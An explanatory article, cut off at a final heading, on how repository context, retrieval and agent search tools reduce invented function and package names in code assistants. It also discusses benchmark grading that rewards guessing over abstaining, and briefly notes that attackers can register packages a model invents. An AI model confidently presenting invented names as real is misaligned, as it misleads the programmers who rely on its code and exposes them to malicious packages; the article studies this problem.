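# How access to local context reduces fabrication in code assistants

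## What code assistants invent and what they can see

A code assistant is a program that writes or edits source code using a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Some assistants answer questions in a chat window, some complete the line a programmer is typing, and others carry out whole tasks by opening files, changing them and running tests. All of them sometimes refer to a function, package, parameter or file that does not exist. Most papers call this hallucination, but the narrower word "fabrication" is clearer because papers use "hallucination" for quite different things. The obvious remedy is to show the model the project it is working on. Researchers can measure how much this reduces fabrication, but it is harder to tell whether it removes the tendency to invent or only hides it until the model lacks information it needs.

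### Where invented names come from

A language model generates code one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks one of them, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Nothing in this process checks whether the names in the generated code exist.

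Suppose an online shop's code defines a function `void_order(order_id, reason)`, which cancels an order and records why. A programmer asks an assistant to cancel the order when a payment fails. The model has never seen this shop's code, so it writes `cancel_order(order_id)`. This is a very good guess, since plenty of shops probably have a function with that name. If this shop had one, the same process would have produced working code.

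*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in a real Java project. The code needed to check whether a simulated character would react to an event, and the project has a method for that, `willReact()`. CodeLlama-7B instead wrote `getReact()`, as the tokens "get", "Re", "act" and a final run of brackets. The brackets had a log-probability of −0.16, or about 85%, so by that point the model was highly confident in a method that does not exist. Its prompt contained a snippet from the project, but not the file that defines `willReact()`. The snippet called `setReact()`, which may well have made `getReact()` more likely, because Java methods often come in get/set pairs.

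Training may also contribute to fabrication. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that many evaluation schemes encourage guessing by rewarding answering over abstaining.

### Kinds of fabrication

Code assistants can invent names at several levels. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined by hand the code that six models of that time wrote for 230 Python tasks from real repositories (a repository is the folder of code, configuration and history that makes up a software project). Most of the examples below come from that paper, and the library function comes from the review by Gao and colleagues.

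| Kind | What the model wrote | What the facts were |
|---|---|---|
| Package | an import of `_lfu_cache` | the environment had no such package |
| Library function | `np.linear_regression(X, y)` | NumPy, a library for numerical work, has no such function |
| Parameter | `datetime.timedelta(year=1)` | `timedelta` accepts days and weeks, but no years |
| Project-specific function | `generate_default_schema()` | the project has `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()` |
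| File path | a path through a folder named `archive` | the path led to no file |

Library functions and their parameters are public, and a model may have learned them in training. The names of a project's own functions and files are often private, and the `cancel_order` error concerns a name of this kind. Packages, which are named bundles of code that programmers install from a public registry such as PyPI for Python, involve both kinds of information. PyPI's catalogue is public, but which packages are installed depends on the machine.

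Project-specific names are common. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier count in which more than 70% of functions in the 100 most popular Java and Python projects on GitHub depended on code outside the function itself.

### Bugs, misuse and wider definitions

If the assistant calls `void_order` correctly but for the wrong customer's order, every name exists, and the mistake is an ordinary bug. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) compare a missing bracket, another ordinary bug, to a grammatical mistake. They reserve "hallucination" for code that conflicts with the facts of the world, which include existing libraries, their APIs (the functions, classes and parameters that software offers to other code) and any context the user has provided.

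Misuse of a real name is harder to distinguish from invention. For example, `void_order(order_id)` calls a real function but leaves out the required reason, so Python reports a TypeError. It reports the same error for `timedelta(year=1)`, where the parameter is invented. Miranda-Pena and colleagues measure library hallucinations by four Python error types (module not found, import, attribute and type) and deliberately include wrong data types, so their figures contain some misuse as well as inventions.

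*Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a paper on replacing outdated API calls, draws a similar distinction between methods that exist nowhere and valid methods called on the wrong object. If the shop's invoices have a `void()` method but its orders do not, `order.void()` calls a real method on the wrong object. If no class has an `annul()` method, `order.annul()` calls an invented one. Both calls fail, and the paper counts both as hallucinations. Chen and colleagues also count misuse of existing APIs as "API hallucination".

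Other definitions are much broader. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes syntax errors, faulty logic, security holes and even untidy code that works, so nearly any defect counts as a hallucination. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the largest class, 43.53% of what they labelled, is code that departs from the requirements of the task. Such code may contain no invented names. A "hallucination rate" from either source is therefore a poor measure of fabrication unless the categories are separated.

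### What each type of assistant can see

A model's input is limited to its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Local context is the part of that input that comes from the user's own project, such as the open file, other files, function signatures, dependency lists, and error messages. Assistants vary widely in how much local context they receive.

A context-free assistant has no access to the programmer's codebase. The programmer types a question into a chat, and the model answers from the prompt and its training. If the programmer asks for code that cancels an order in a shop application, the model can only guess the name of the existing function, unless the programmer pastes its definition into the chat.

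Completion from the open file gives the model the code before and after the cursor. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) uses this context as its "no retrieval" baseline, but another paper's baseline may be a bare prompt, which matters when comparing studies. How much the open file helps depends on what it happens to contain. The model can copy the name `void_order` if the file already calls it forty lines further up, but otherwise the file mostly supplies hints about style.

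In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the rest of the repository for relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model writes anything. Chat tools do this too. Microsoft says Copilot Chat builds an index of the codebase and searches it when answering a question seems to require more of the project.

A coding agent can retrieve information itself. It works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result is added to the context for the next step. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that tools let the model read code, edit files and run commands, rather than only respond with text. The term "repository-aware" applies to any assistant that receives or can fetch parts of the repository, from one given ten retrieved snippets to an agent with access to the whole folder.

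### How project text gets into the prompt

Retrieval starts by cutting files into chunks, because a repository rarely fits in the context window and most of it is irrelevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues slid a window of 20 lines down each file, two lines at a time. Other methods follow the structure of the code. One makes each whole function a chunk, and another keeps only class headers, fields and method signatures. Wu and colleagues compared four methods and found that whole-function chunks did worst, with 3.57 to 5.64 percentage points fewer exact matches with the original code on their main benchmark. The signature method drops functions whose names begin with an underscore, which marks them as private in Python, so a search over its chunks could not have returned the shop's function if it had been named `_void_order`.

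The next step ranks the chunks against a query, which may be the user's request or the code around the cursor. The standard keyword method is BM25. It gives a chunk *d* a score for the query's terms *t*:

score(d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t,d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t,d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

Here f(t,d) is the number of times the term occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length, and L is the average chunk length. The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a term raises the score, and b sets the penalty for long chunks. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare terms more weight. It is ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)], where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the term. *CodeGrep* (2026) uses a typical set-up, with k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75. It takes a bug report and its error trace as the query, scores whole Python files, and passes the top two to the agent.

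Suppose the shop's code is split into 200 chunks, of which 60 contain "order" and four contain "cancel". The weights are then about 0.84 for "order" and 3.78 for "cancel", so a chunk about cancelling a newsletter can easily outrank the definition of `void_order`. That definition matches on "order" alone, and only if the software splits names at the underscore. A comment containing "cancel" above the function would solve the problem, but not every project has such comments.

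Embedding search depends less on shared words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The search measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and the chunk's. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) does this in the usual way, encoding the query and the chunks separately, scaling every vector to length one, and ranking by dot product, which then equals the cosine. "Void" and "cancel" mean nearly the same thing here, so the right chunk should rank near the top. But similarity is still a guess about relevance, and a nearby chunk that only mentions cancellations may score higher than the definition.

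Whichever method does the ranking, the highest-ranked chunks go into the prompt before the user's code until they reach a fixed size limit. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the limit was ten chunks and between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

Static analysis reads code without running it and lists which names exist and how they connect. Chen and colleagues follow the current file's import statements to other project files and reduce each of those to its class definitions, fields and function signatures, leaving out the bodies. They add the functions that are valid at the cursor. A language server, the background program behind an editor's "go to definition" command, can supply similar facts. *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for writing unit tests, uses one to look up argument types and the signatures of called functions, and compares this approach with BM25,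 embeddings, supplying the whole file and supplying only the function.

In the shop example, the model needs only one line from static analysis, `void_order(order_id, reason)`, which is exact and takes only a few tokens. But the method of Chen and colleagues reaches other files through imports, so it won't find that line if the payment file does not yet import the orders module. Many systems combine methods because of gaps like this. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys combinations of exact name matching, keywords, embeddings and graphs in which files and functions are nodes, linked by imports and calls.

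Agents get their context through tool calls. The code editor Zed offers its agent a `grep` tool that searches file contents for a pattern, a `find_path` tool that looks for files by name, and a `diagnostics` tool that returns current errors and warnings. In the shop's code, an agent might grep for `cancel_order` and get nothing, try `order(` instead, find the definition of `void_order`, read it and write the correct call. The empty first result is evidence that `cancel_order` does not exist, and the agent can respond by searching again, which a one-shot retrieval system cannot do.

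Agents can also use embeddings. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that adding them cut time per task by 2% in the company's tests, with no change in quality, so an agent that could already grep apparently had little need for them. These methods all depend on the agent searching before it writes. Tool calls can also contain fabrications. In *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), an agent imported `env` from a module that offers only `Env`.

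### Units of measurement

Studies report fabrication rates in at least four ways: the share of mentioned names of a given kind that are invented, the share of responses that contain at least one fabrication, the share of failed code samples that failed because of a fabrication, and the share of agent runs in which a fabrication occurred at any point, even if the agent later corrected it.

The share of mentioned functions that are invented can differ widely from the share of responses that contain an invented function. For example, if a model answers ten questions and names five functions in each answer, it makes fifty mentions. If two of those names are invented and appear in different answers, 4% of mentions are invented and 20% of responses contain an invention. If both appear in the same answer, the share of mentions is still 4%, but the share of responses is 10%.

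Long agent runs widen the gap further. If 4% of calls contain an error and errors are independent, a run of 30 calls has a 1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71% chance of containing at least one. Real errors cluster, so the true figure is lower and cannot be calculated from the per-call rate alone. Shan and colleagues found that 7.9% of calls were bad. If those errors had been independent, roughly 90% of runs would have contained at least one, but only 43.9% did.

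The rate of invented packages can also be higher when counted by mention than by response, because many responses name no packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models for invented packages. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five by mention (5.02%) but the lowest by response (2.15%). It had refused, or returned no usable code, on nearly a third of the prompts. Refusals contain no package names, so they lower the rate by response without changing the rate by mention.

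Measuring fabrication as a share of failed samples is the most misleading way to judge whether context helps. For example, an assistant might attempt 100 coding tasks. Without context, 60 fail, 30 of them because of an invented name. With context, 30 fail, 18 of them for that reason. Fabrication has fallen from 30% to 18% of all samples but risen from 50% to 60% of failures. A reader who sees only the share of failures will conclude that context made things worse.

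Published figures use either failures or all samples as the base. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect API use accounted for 31.67% of erroneous code. Le Quang and colleagues report shares of all samples but list passes separately, so their figures can be converted to shares of failures. For Rust without added context, they attribute 48.05% of samples to API hallucination and report that 6.98% passed, which makes API hallucination 51.7% of the failures.

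## Two accounts of how context lowers fabrication

If an assistant invents fewer names once it can see the project, there are two possible explanations. One is that context only supplies names, so the model copies the ones it can see and invents as readily as before when a name is missing. The other is that seeing the project also makes the model less likely to invent names it cannot see. An ordinary comparison of an assistant with and without context cannot distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters a great deal to a programmer whose tool has failed to retrieve the right file.

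### Splitting the fabrication rate

A simple formula separates the two explanations:

F = c · h₁ + (1 − c) · h₀

A "needed name" is one that a correct solution has to use. F is the share of needed names that the model replaces with invented ones, and c is the share that appear in the context. The model invents a replacement at rate h₁ when the needed name is in the context and at rate h₀ when it is not. Even h₁ is above zero, because a model can overlook a definition in a long prompt or write a more common name instead.

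Suppose the fabrication rate is 5% for names that are in the context (h₁ = 0.05) and 50% for names that are missing (h₀ = 0.5). If the context holds 90% of the needed names, the overall rate F is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 9.5%. If worse retrieval reduces that share to half, F rises to 27.5% with the same model. Even at 9.5%, slightly more than half of the fabrications come from the 10% of names that are missing.

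A different assistant could have the same 9.5% fabrication rate if its retrieval found only half of the needed names but it invented just 14% of the missing ones. F would then be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 9.5%. In a messy project where only a fifth of the needed names reach the prompt, the rate would rise to 41% for the assistant with h₀ = 0.5 and to about 12% for the one with h₀ = 0.14. No one could have predicted this difference from a single fabrication rate measured where retrieval works well.

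It helps to split h₀ as well:

h₀ = g · (1 − r)

Here g is the share of missing names for which the model writes a guess, rather than requesting the file or reporting that the function is not in its context, and r is the share of those guesses that are correct. In the online shop example, if the prompt shows `void_invoice` and `void_refund` from neighbouring files, the model may well guess `void_order` correctly without seeing it. That raises r and lowers h₀, although the model guesses as often as before. If the model instead reports that its context contains no function for cancelling orders, g falls, and only a fall in g means that the tendency to invent names has weakened.

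h₀ also depends on the kind of name, because a model may have learned public library functions in training but not private ones. A study that mostly uses popular libraries will therefore show a low h₀ and little benefit from context, and its result will not apply to a company's own code.

### What each explanation predicts

The most obvious experiment compares a bare prompt with one that includes the needed definitions. In the bare prompt c is 0, so F equals h₀. In the full prompt c is 1, so F equals h₁. The comparison shows whether supplying names reduces fabrication, but it cannot show whether context lowers h₀, because no name is missing from the full prompt.

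Testing that requires a third condition, in which the model sees the project but the experimenter has removed the needed definition and every other use of the name. The table gives the predictions for this condition. It also includes the possibilities that irrelevant context may make invention more likely and that an agent may look up names that were missing at the start.

| What context does | Invention when the needed name is missing but other project code is visible | Effect of a fall in c |
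|---|---|---|
| Only supplies names | Same as with a bare prompt | F climbs back towards the bare-prompt rate |
| Also lowers h₀ | Lower than with a bare prompt | F rises much less |
| Misleads when irrelevant | Higher than with a bare prompt | F can end up above the bare-prompt rate |
| Lets an agent look names up | Low with search tools, back to the bare-prompt rate without them | F hardly moves until searches start to fail |

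The visible `setReact()` call in the Java example from Chen and colleagues may have led to the invented `getReact()`, which hints that context can mislead. Experiments with insufficient context are a better test of this than a single case.

An agent's low rate of invention can come from searching rather than restraint. Suppose an agent starts with none of the names it needs, finds 80% of them by searching, and then behaves like the model in the first example. It invents 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 14%, of the names that were missing at the start, the same rate as the assistant that seemed restrained above. But it still invents half of the names it fails to find. Searching raised c during the task, and without the search tool the rate would be 50%.

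Another difficulty is that retrieval does not miss names at random. A keyword search for "cancel" misses `void_order` because the name does not resemble the request, and a model would guess the name wrongly for the same reason. Better retrieval may find the easy names and still miss the hard ones, which would raise the measured h₀ even though the model's behaviour had not changed. Removing definitions at random avoids this problem, but comparing good and bad retrieval systems does not.

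### Why a model guesses when a name is missing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) present the best-known theory of h₀ in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They trace false statements to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful and judge the result largely by benchmark scores.

The pretraining argument turns a text generator into a classifier. Take any candidate statement, look up the probability that the model gives it, and label it valid if that probability is above a threshold. If this classifier often mislabels statements, the model must also generate false ones:

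err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the training data at the threshold, and standard pretraining keeps it small.

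Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates. A model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones, so it does badly as a classifier and must also do badly as a generator. Kalai and colleagues derive from this the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule uses the number of facts seen once to estimate how many are missing from the data.

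A function in a private project is an extreme case because it never appears in the training data. The analogy with birthdays is limited, though, because programmers choose names by convention, so a guess at a function name has a much better chance than one in 365 of being right. The theory's definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, and Kalai and colleagues say that the theory does not cover mistakes that depend on hidden context. For example, a call to `cancel_order` can be correct in one shop's code and invented in another's, and a prompt without that code doesn't show which.

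The earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, fits private code even less well. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version deals with text generated without a prompt, and that a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. By that standard, a correct call to a private `void_order` would be a hallucination for a model trained on public code. The 2025 paper adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know", which any account of coding needs.

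That option means a high h₀ is not inevitable. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives post-training because of how benchmarks award points. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability r of being right, its expected score is r, while declining to answer scores zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

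One of the nine is SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real reported problems in software projects and then runs unit tests on the fix. If the shop's task were in that format and `cancel_order` had a 20% chance of being the right name, guessing it would score 0.2 on average. Asking which function cancels orders would score 0, although most programmers would much prefer the question. An invented function usually crashes the test, but a crash scores the same as a blank answer.

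The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

r − (1 − r) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if r is greater than t. With t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, and the guess at `cancel_order` now has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. They would add such targets to established benchmarks, SWE-bench included, because a few separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the scores that reward guessing. Retraining a model to unlearn particular invented names is another way to lower h₀ without touching c.

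The arithmetic stays the same when the prompt contains more of the project but still lacks the needed name. Kalai and colleagues similarly say that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but all-or-nothing grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. So the theory favours the view that context mostly supplies names. It also suggests that models trained with search tools should learn to use them, because looking up `void_order` raises the chance of success from 20% to nearly 100%. They would then fall back on guessing when a search failed.

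This is a theory about the best strategy for a test-taker, and real models may follow that strategy only loosely. Post-training also includes methods that reduce hallucinations, as the paper acknowledges, so the incentive's effect on a given model has to be measured.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

For context to lower g, some part of the model has to detect that a name is missing or unfamiliar. This is hard to check by inspecting the model. It learns its strategies during training and encodes them in billions of computations that developers cannot interpret directly, as Anthropic explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Interpretability researchers try to find meaningful parts in those computations.

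In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's open Gemma 2 models and reproduced the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal state as a combination of a few components from a very large set. Ideally, each component stands for one thing a person could name.

They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for components that were active on one group and inactive on the other across all four types of entity. The clearest ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one component responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

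These components also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities while artificially strengthening one component at a time. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model decline nearly every question. Removing that component from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the unmodified model declined to answer, but it made up an answer when the "known" component was strengthened.

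The added signal was about twice as large as the model's entire internal state at that point, yet strengthening the "known" component lowered refusals only slightly on average. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model, and all three models are small by current standards. Still, the experiments show that a model can carry a signal that it lacks information, and that this signal can determine whether the model declines or invents an answer.

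None of the four entity types involves code, and going from basketball players to functions is a substantial step. The question "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" contains the unfamiliar name. A request to cancel an order contains only familiar words, and the model has to produce the unfamiliar name, `void_order`, itself. A signal that responds to unfamiliar names in the prompt may therefore never respond to `void_order`.

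Local context could push such a signal in either direction. A prompt that mentions an unfamiliar class called `OrderLedger` without showing its methods might trigger the "unknown" component and lead the model to ask for the definition. But if the prompt mentions the class twenty times, the class might look familiar, and the model might then guess its methods. This is speculation, and testing it would mean repeating the experiment on project code with the definitions removed.

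### How much guessing varies between models

Models differ in how often they guess, so h₀ can't be treated as a fixed property of the technology. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models get no context or tools, and they are instructed to answer only if they are confident and to treat declining as better than being wrong.

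The benchmark's "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

So it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it doesn't give the right one. This rate is close to g when lucky guesses are rare.

Current models guess at very different rates. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The next month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude and GPT figures are for maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. Newer or stronger models do not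 reliably guess less, since GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than the GPT-6 Astra it replaced, and Carbon guesses more than Argon.

A model can answer fewer questions correctly and still guess less often. Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, yet Argon has the lower hallucination rate. The contrast is starker in the 2025 results, where Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. The 2025 and 2026 rates are not comparable, because the Artificial Analysis (2026) update of the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy or were already public.

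The same figures illustrate the argument about grading. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly. Argon answered 48% correctly and about 2% incorrectly. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put Opus 5.5 about 17 points ahead, but its lead in net score is only two points.

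These rates come from questions about public facts, not from writing code. The benchmark covers software engineering, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* breaks those results down by programming language, but no question depends on a repository. One question is which type of error JavaScript throws when a program applies the `delete` operator to `super.prop`. The instructions also invite the model to decline, which a request for code seldom does, so a model that declines to answer on the benchmark may still guess when a programmer asks for a working function.

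Even so, with a spread this wide, two assistants could fabricate at fairly similar rates in a well-indexed project and at very different rates in a poorly indexed one. Suppose h₀ in code really did range from 4% to 59%, with h₁ at 5%. When the context holds 90% of the needed names, the two extremes give fabrication rates of about 5% and 10%. When it holds only half, they give about 5% and 32%.

A model's tendency to guess at facts it can't recall may matter less when it can check them. Jackson and colleagues suggest, however, that models with low hallucination rates are well suited to work with tools, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can use a tool to fill it, while a badly calibrated model may fail to use a tool it needs. Coding results so far show no clear sign that guessing hurts performance. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 62 and Gemini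 4 Carbon at 59 on a separate index of coding agents, despite hallucination rates of 50% and 11%, respectively. Each model ran in its developer's own agent software, and the index measures task performance rather than invented names. Still, this result would be expected if agents that can read the repository seldom need to rely on memory.

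## Fabrication rates when the assistant sees no project

With a bare prompt, the fabrication rate F equals h₀, the baseline for any claim about how much context helps. The largest measurements of h₀ count invented packages, because registries such as PyPI (Python) and npm (JavaScript) publish the names of all their packages, so a program can check millions of mentions without running any code. Researchers also study invented packages for security reasons, since an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malware. These studies mostly report the share of mentioned packages that do not exist, which is only a rough approximation of F, because F counts the names that a correct solution needs.

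### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave 16 models coding tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the tasks came from popular Stack Overflow questions, and Llama 2 wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The three commercial models, all versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and the 13 open models invented 21.7%. In Python, the rates ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for CodeLlama 7B.

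The models were already old when Spracklen and colleagues presented these results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, so the rates are out of date. Their findings about the nature of the mistake have probably aged better. They reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. 43% of the names came back every time, while 39% never did. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens raised the rate slightly on average. So, as with `getReact()`, the model often gives a high probability to something that does not exist, and a large part of the problem is not due to chance in sampling.

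Most of the invented Python package names were not typing errors, since only 13.4% were within two character edits of a real package and nearly half were at least six edits away. Of the invented names, 8.7% belong to real packages on npm but not on PyPI, and almost none belong to packages since deleted from PyPI.

### The same prompts on newer models

Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, Churilov checks the names against the live registries and replaces all the earlier figures. A name counts as absent only if two separate lookups fail to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If someone registered the package after the model mentioned it, the mention still counts as an invention.

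The first three columns of figures below are shares of package mentions, and the fourth is the share of responses with at least one fabrication. The last column is the fourth recalculated without refusals, using the refusal rates in the paper.

| Model | All mentions | Python | JavaScript | Responses | Responses, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
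| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, now has a fabrication rate similar to those of the commercial models. The commercial models' rates seem not to have improved in two years, since all five rates fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the old commercial average of 5.2%.

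This comparison is imperfect because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the generated code. Spracklen and colleagues also used install commands, but these supplied under 5% of their Python package mentions. The rest came from follow-up prompts that asked the model which packages its code required or which would be useful for the task.

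The method hardly matters for GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.77% of the package names in its Python install commands, close to its overall rate. But 12 of the 13 open models had lower fabrication rates in install commands than overall. CodeLlama 7B's rate was 26.12% overall and 16.15% in install commands. Some of the overall gap between open and commercial models therefore came from differences in how well they answered requests for lists.

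All five models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests this is because Python's package names follow less regular conventions, which leaves more ways to build a plausible wrong one. The change of method may also contribute. Unlike JavaScript code, Python code often imports a package under a name that differs from its registry name, and the correction for this covers only about 1,157 common names.

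All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Just over half differ by a single edit from the name of a registered package. In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one model. Churilov suggests that tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which then enters every model developer's training data, and that models may apply a naming convention too broadly. In one response, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/auto` and then the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`.

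The rates are from spring 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released successors to the models tested. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and was run on its lowest reasoning setting. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may be in the newer models' training data, which would make the rates too low.

### How counting moves the rate

A package's registry name and its import name can differ. Python programmers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. A program that looks up `cv2` as a package name may wrongly count it as invented. Churilov's earlier versions made this mistake. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the revision cut the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were import names of real packages. Rates fell by about a fifth for every model. Twenty-six names on the earlier list of shared inventions turned out to be correct imports.

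Standard-library modules cause a similar error. Modules such as `os` and `math` come with Python, so they don't need to be installed and have no entry on PyPI. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found that eight small open models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they mentioned, or 32.3% if standard-library modules count as inventions. With one of the defences switched on, the difference between the two rates reached 9.4 percentage points.

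Djire and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated Python rates by up to that amount, but the figure comes from their own models with the correction turned off, and they did not recount earlier data. When Churilov applied the same correction to the 2026 responses, it removed no names. The error is real, but its size has to be checked in each study.

Refusals mainly affect how the models rank. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly a third of the prompts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 1.27%. Excluding refusals moves GPT-5.4-mini from the lowest fabrication rate per response to the third lowest. Some of its empty answers may have been appropriate, since not every Stack Overflow question calls for code.

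The wording of the request can matter more than any of these corrections. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, put the same programming questions to GPT-4o-mini in several forms. With the plain question, 8.36% of the Python packages it named were fabricated. When the prompt asked for a package along with the code, the rate rose to 37.09%. The model can answer a plain question with the standard library or a package it has seen thousands of times, but when asked for a package, it usually names one even where no obvious one exists. In the formula for h₀, the request raises g, the share of cases in which the model guesses.

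This helps explain why two 2026 studies report rates of about 5% and about 25% for the same language. Djire and colleagues asked only for a list of packages. They used models with one to eight billion parameters and ran them at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the choice of tokens fairly random. Even among these models, fabrication rates ranged from 12.1% for Gemma 3 4B to 35.6% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. Their 24.7% figure describes small models answering one kind of request, so it would be a poor estimate for a current commercial assistant writing code.

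The choice of language and the extraction rules can shift the result considerably, as a study of Rust shows. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six models 2,794 Rust tasks and checked the crates (Rust's packages) in the resulting code. They found that 22.23% of the references were to crates that do not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, which is about three times its Python rate in Churilov's study. Neither a larger model nor a lower temperature made a consistent difference.

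In 45.47% of the cases counted as fabrication, the model treated a real Rust module, such as `thread` from the standard library, as a separate package (a "crate"). Without these, the fabrication rate would be roughly 12%. Even that may be too high, because the ten most frequent fabricated names include `trefcell`, `tu32` and `thashset`. These look like the Rust types `RefCell`, `u32` and `HashSet` with a "t" added from a badly parsed tab character, which would make them errors of the extraction program rather than the models.

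### Retrieved lists of real packages

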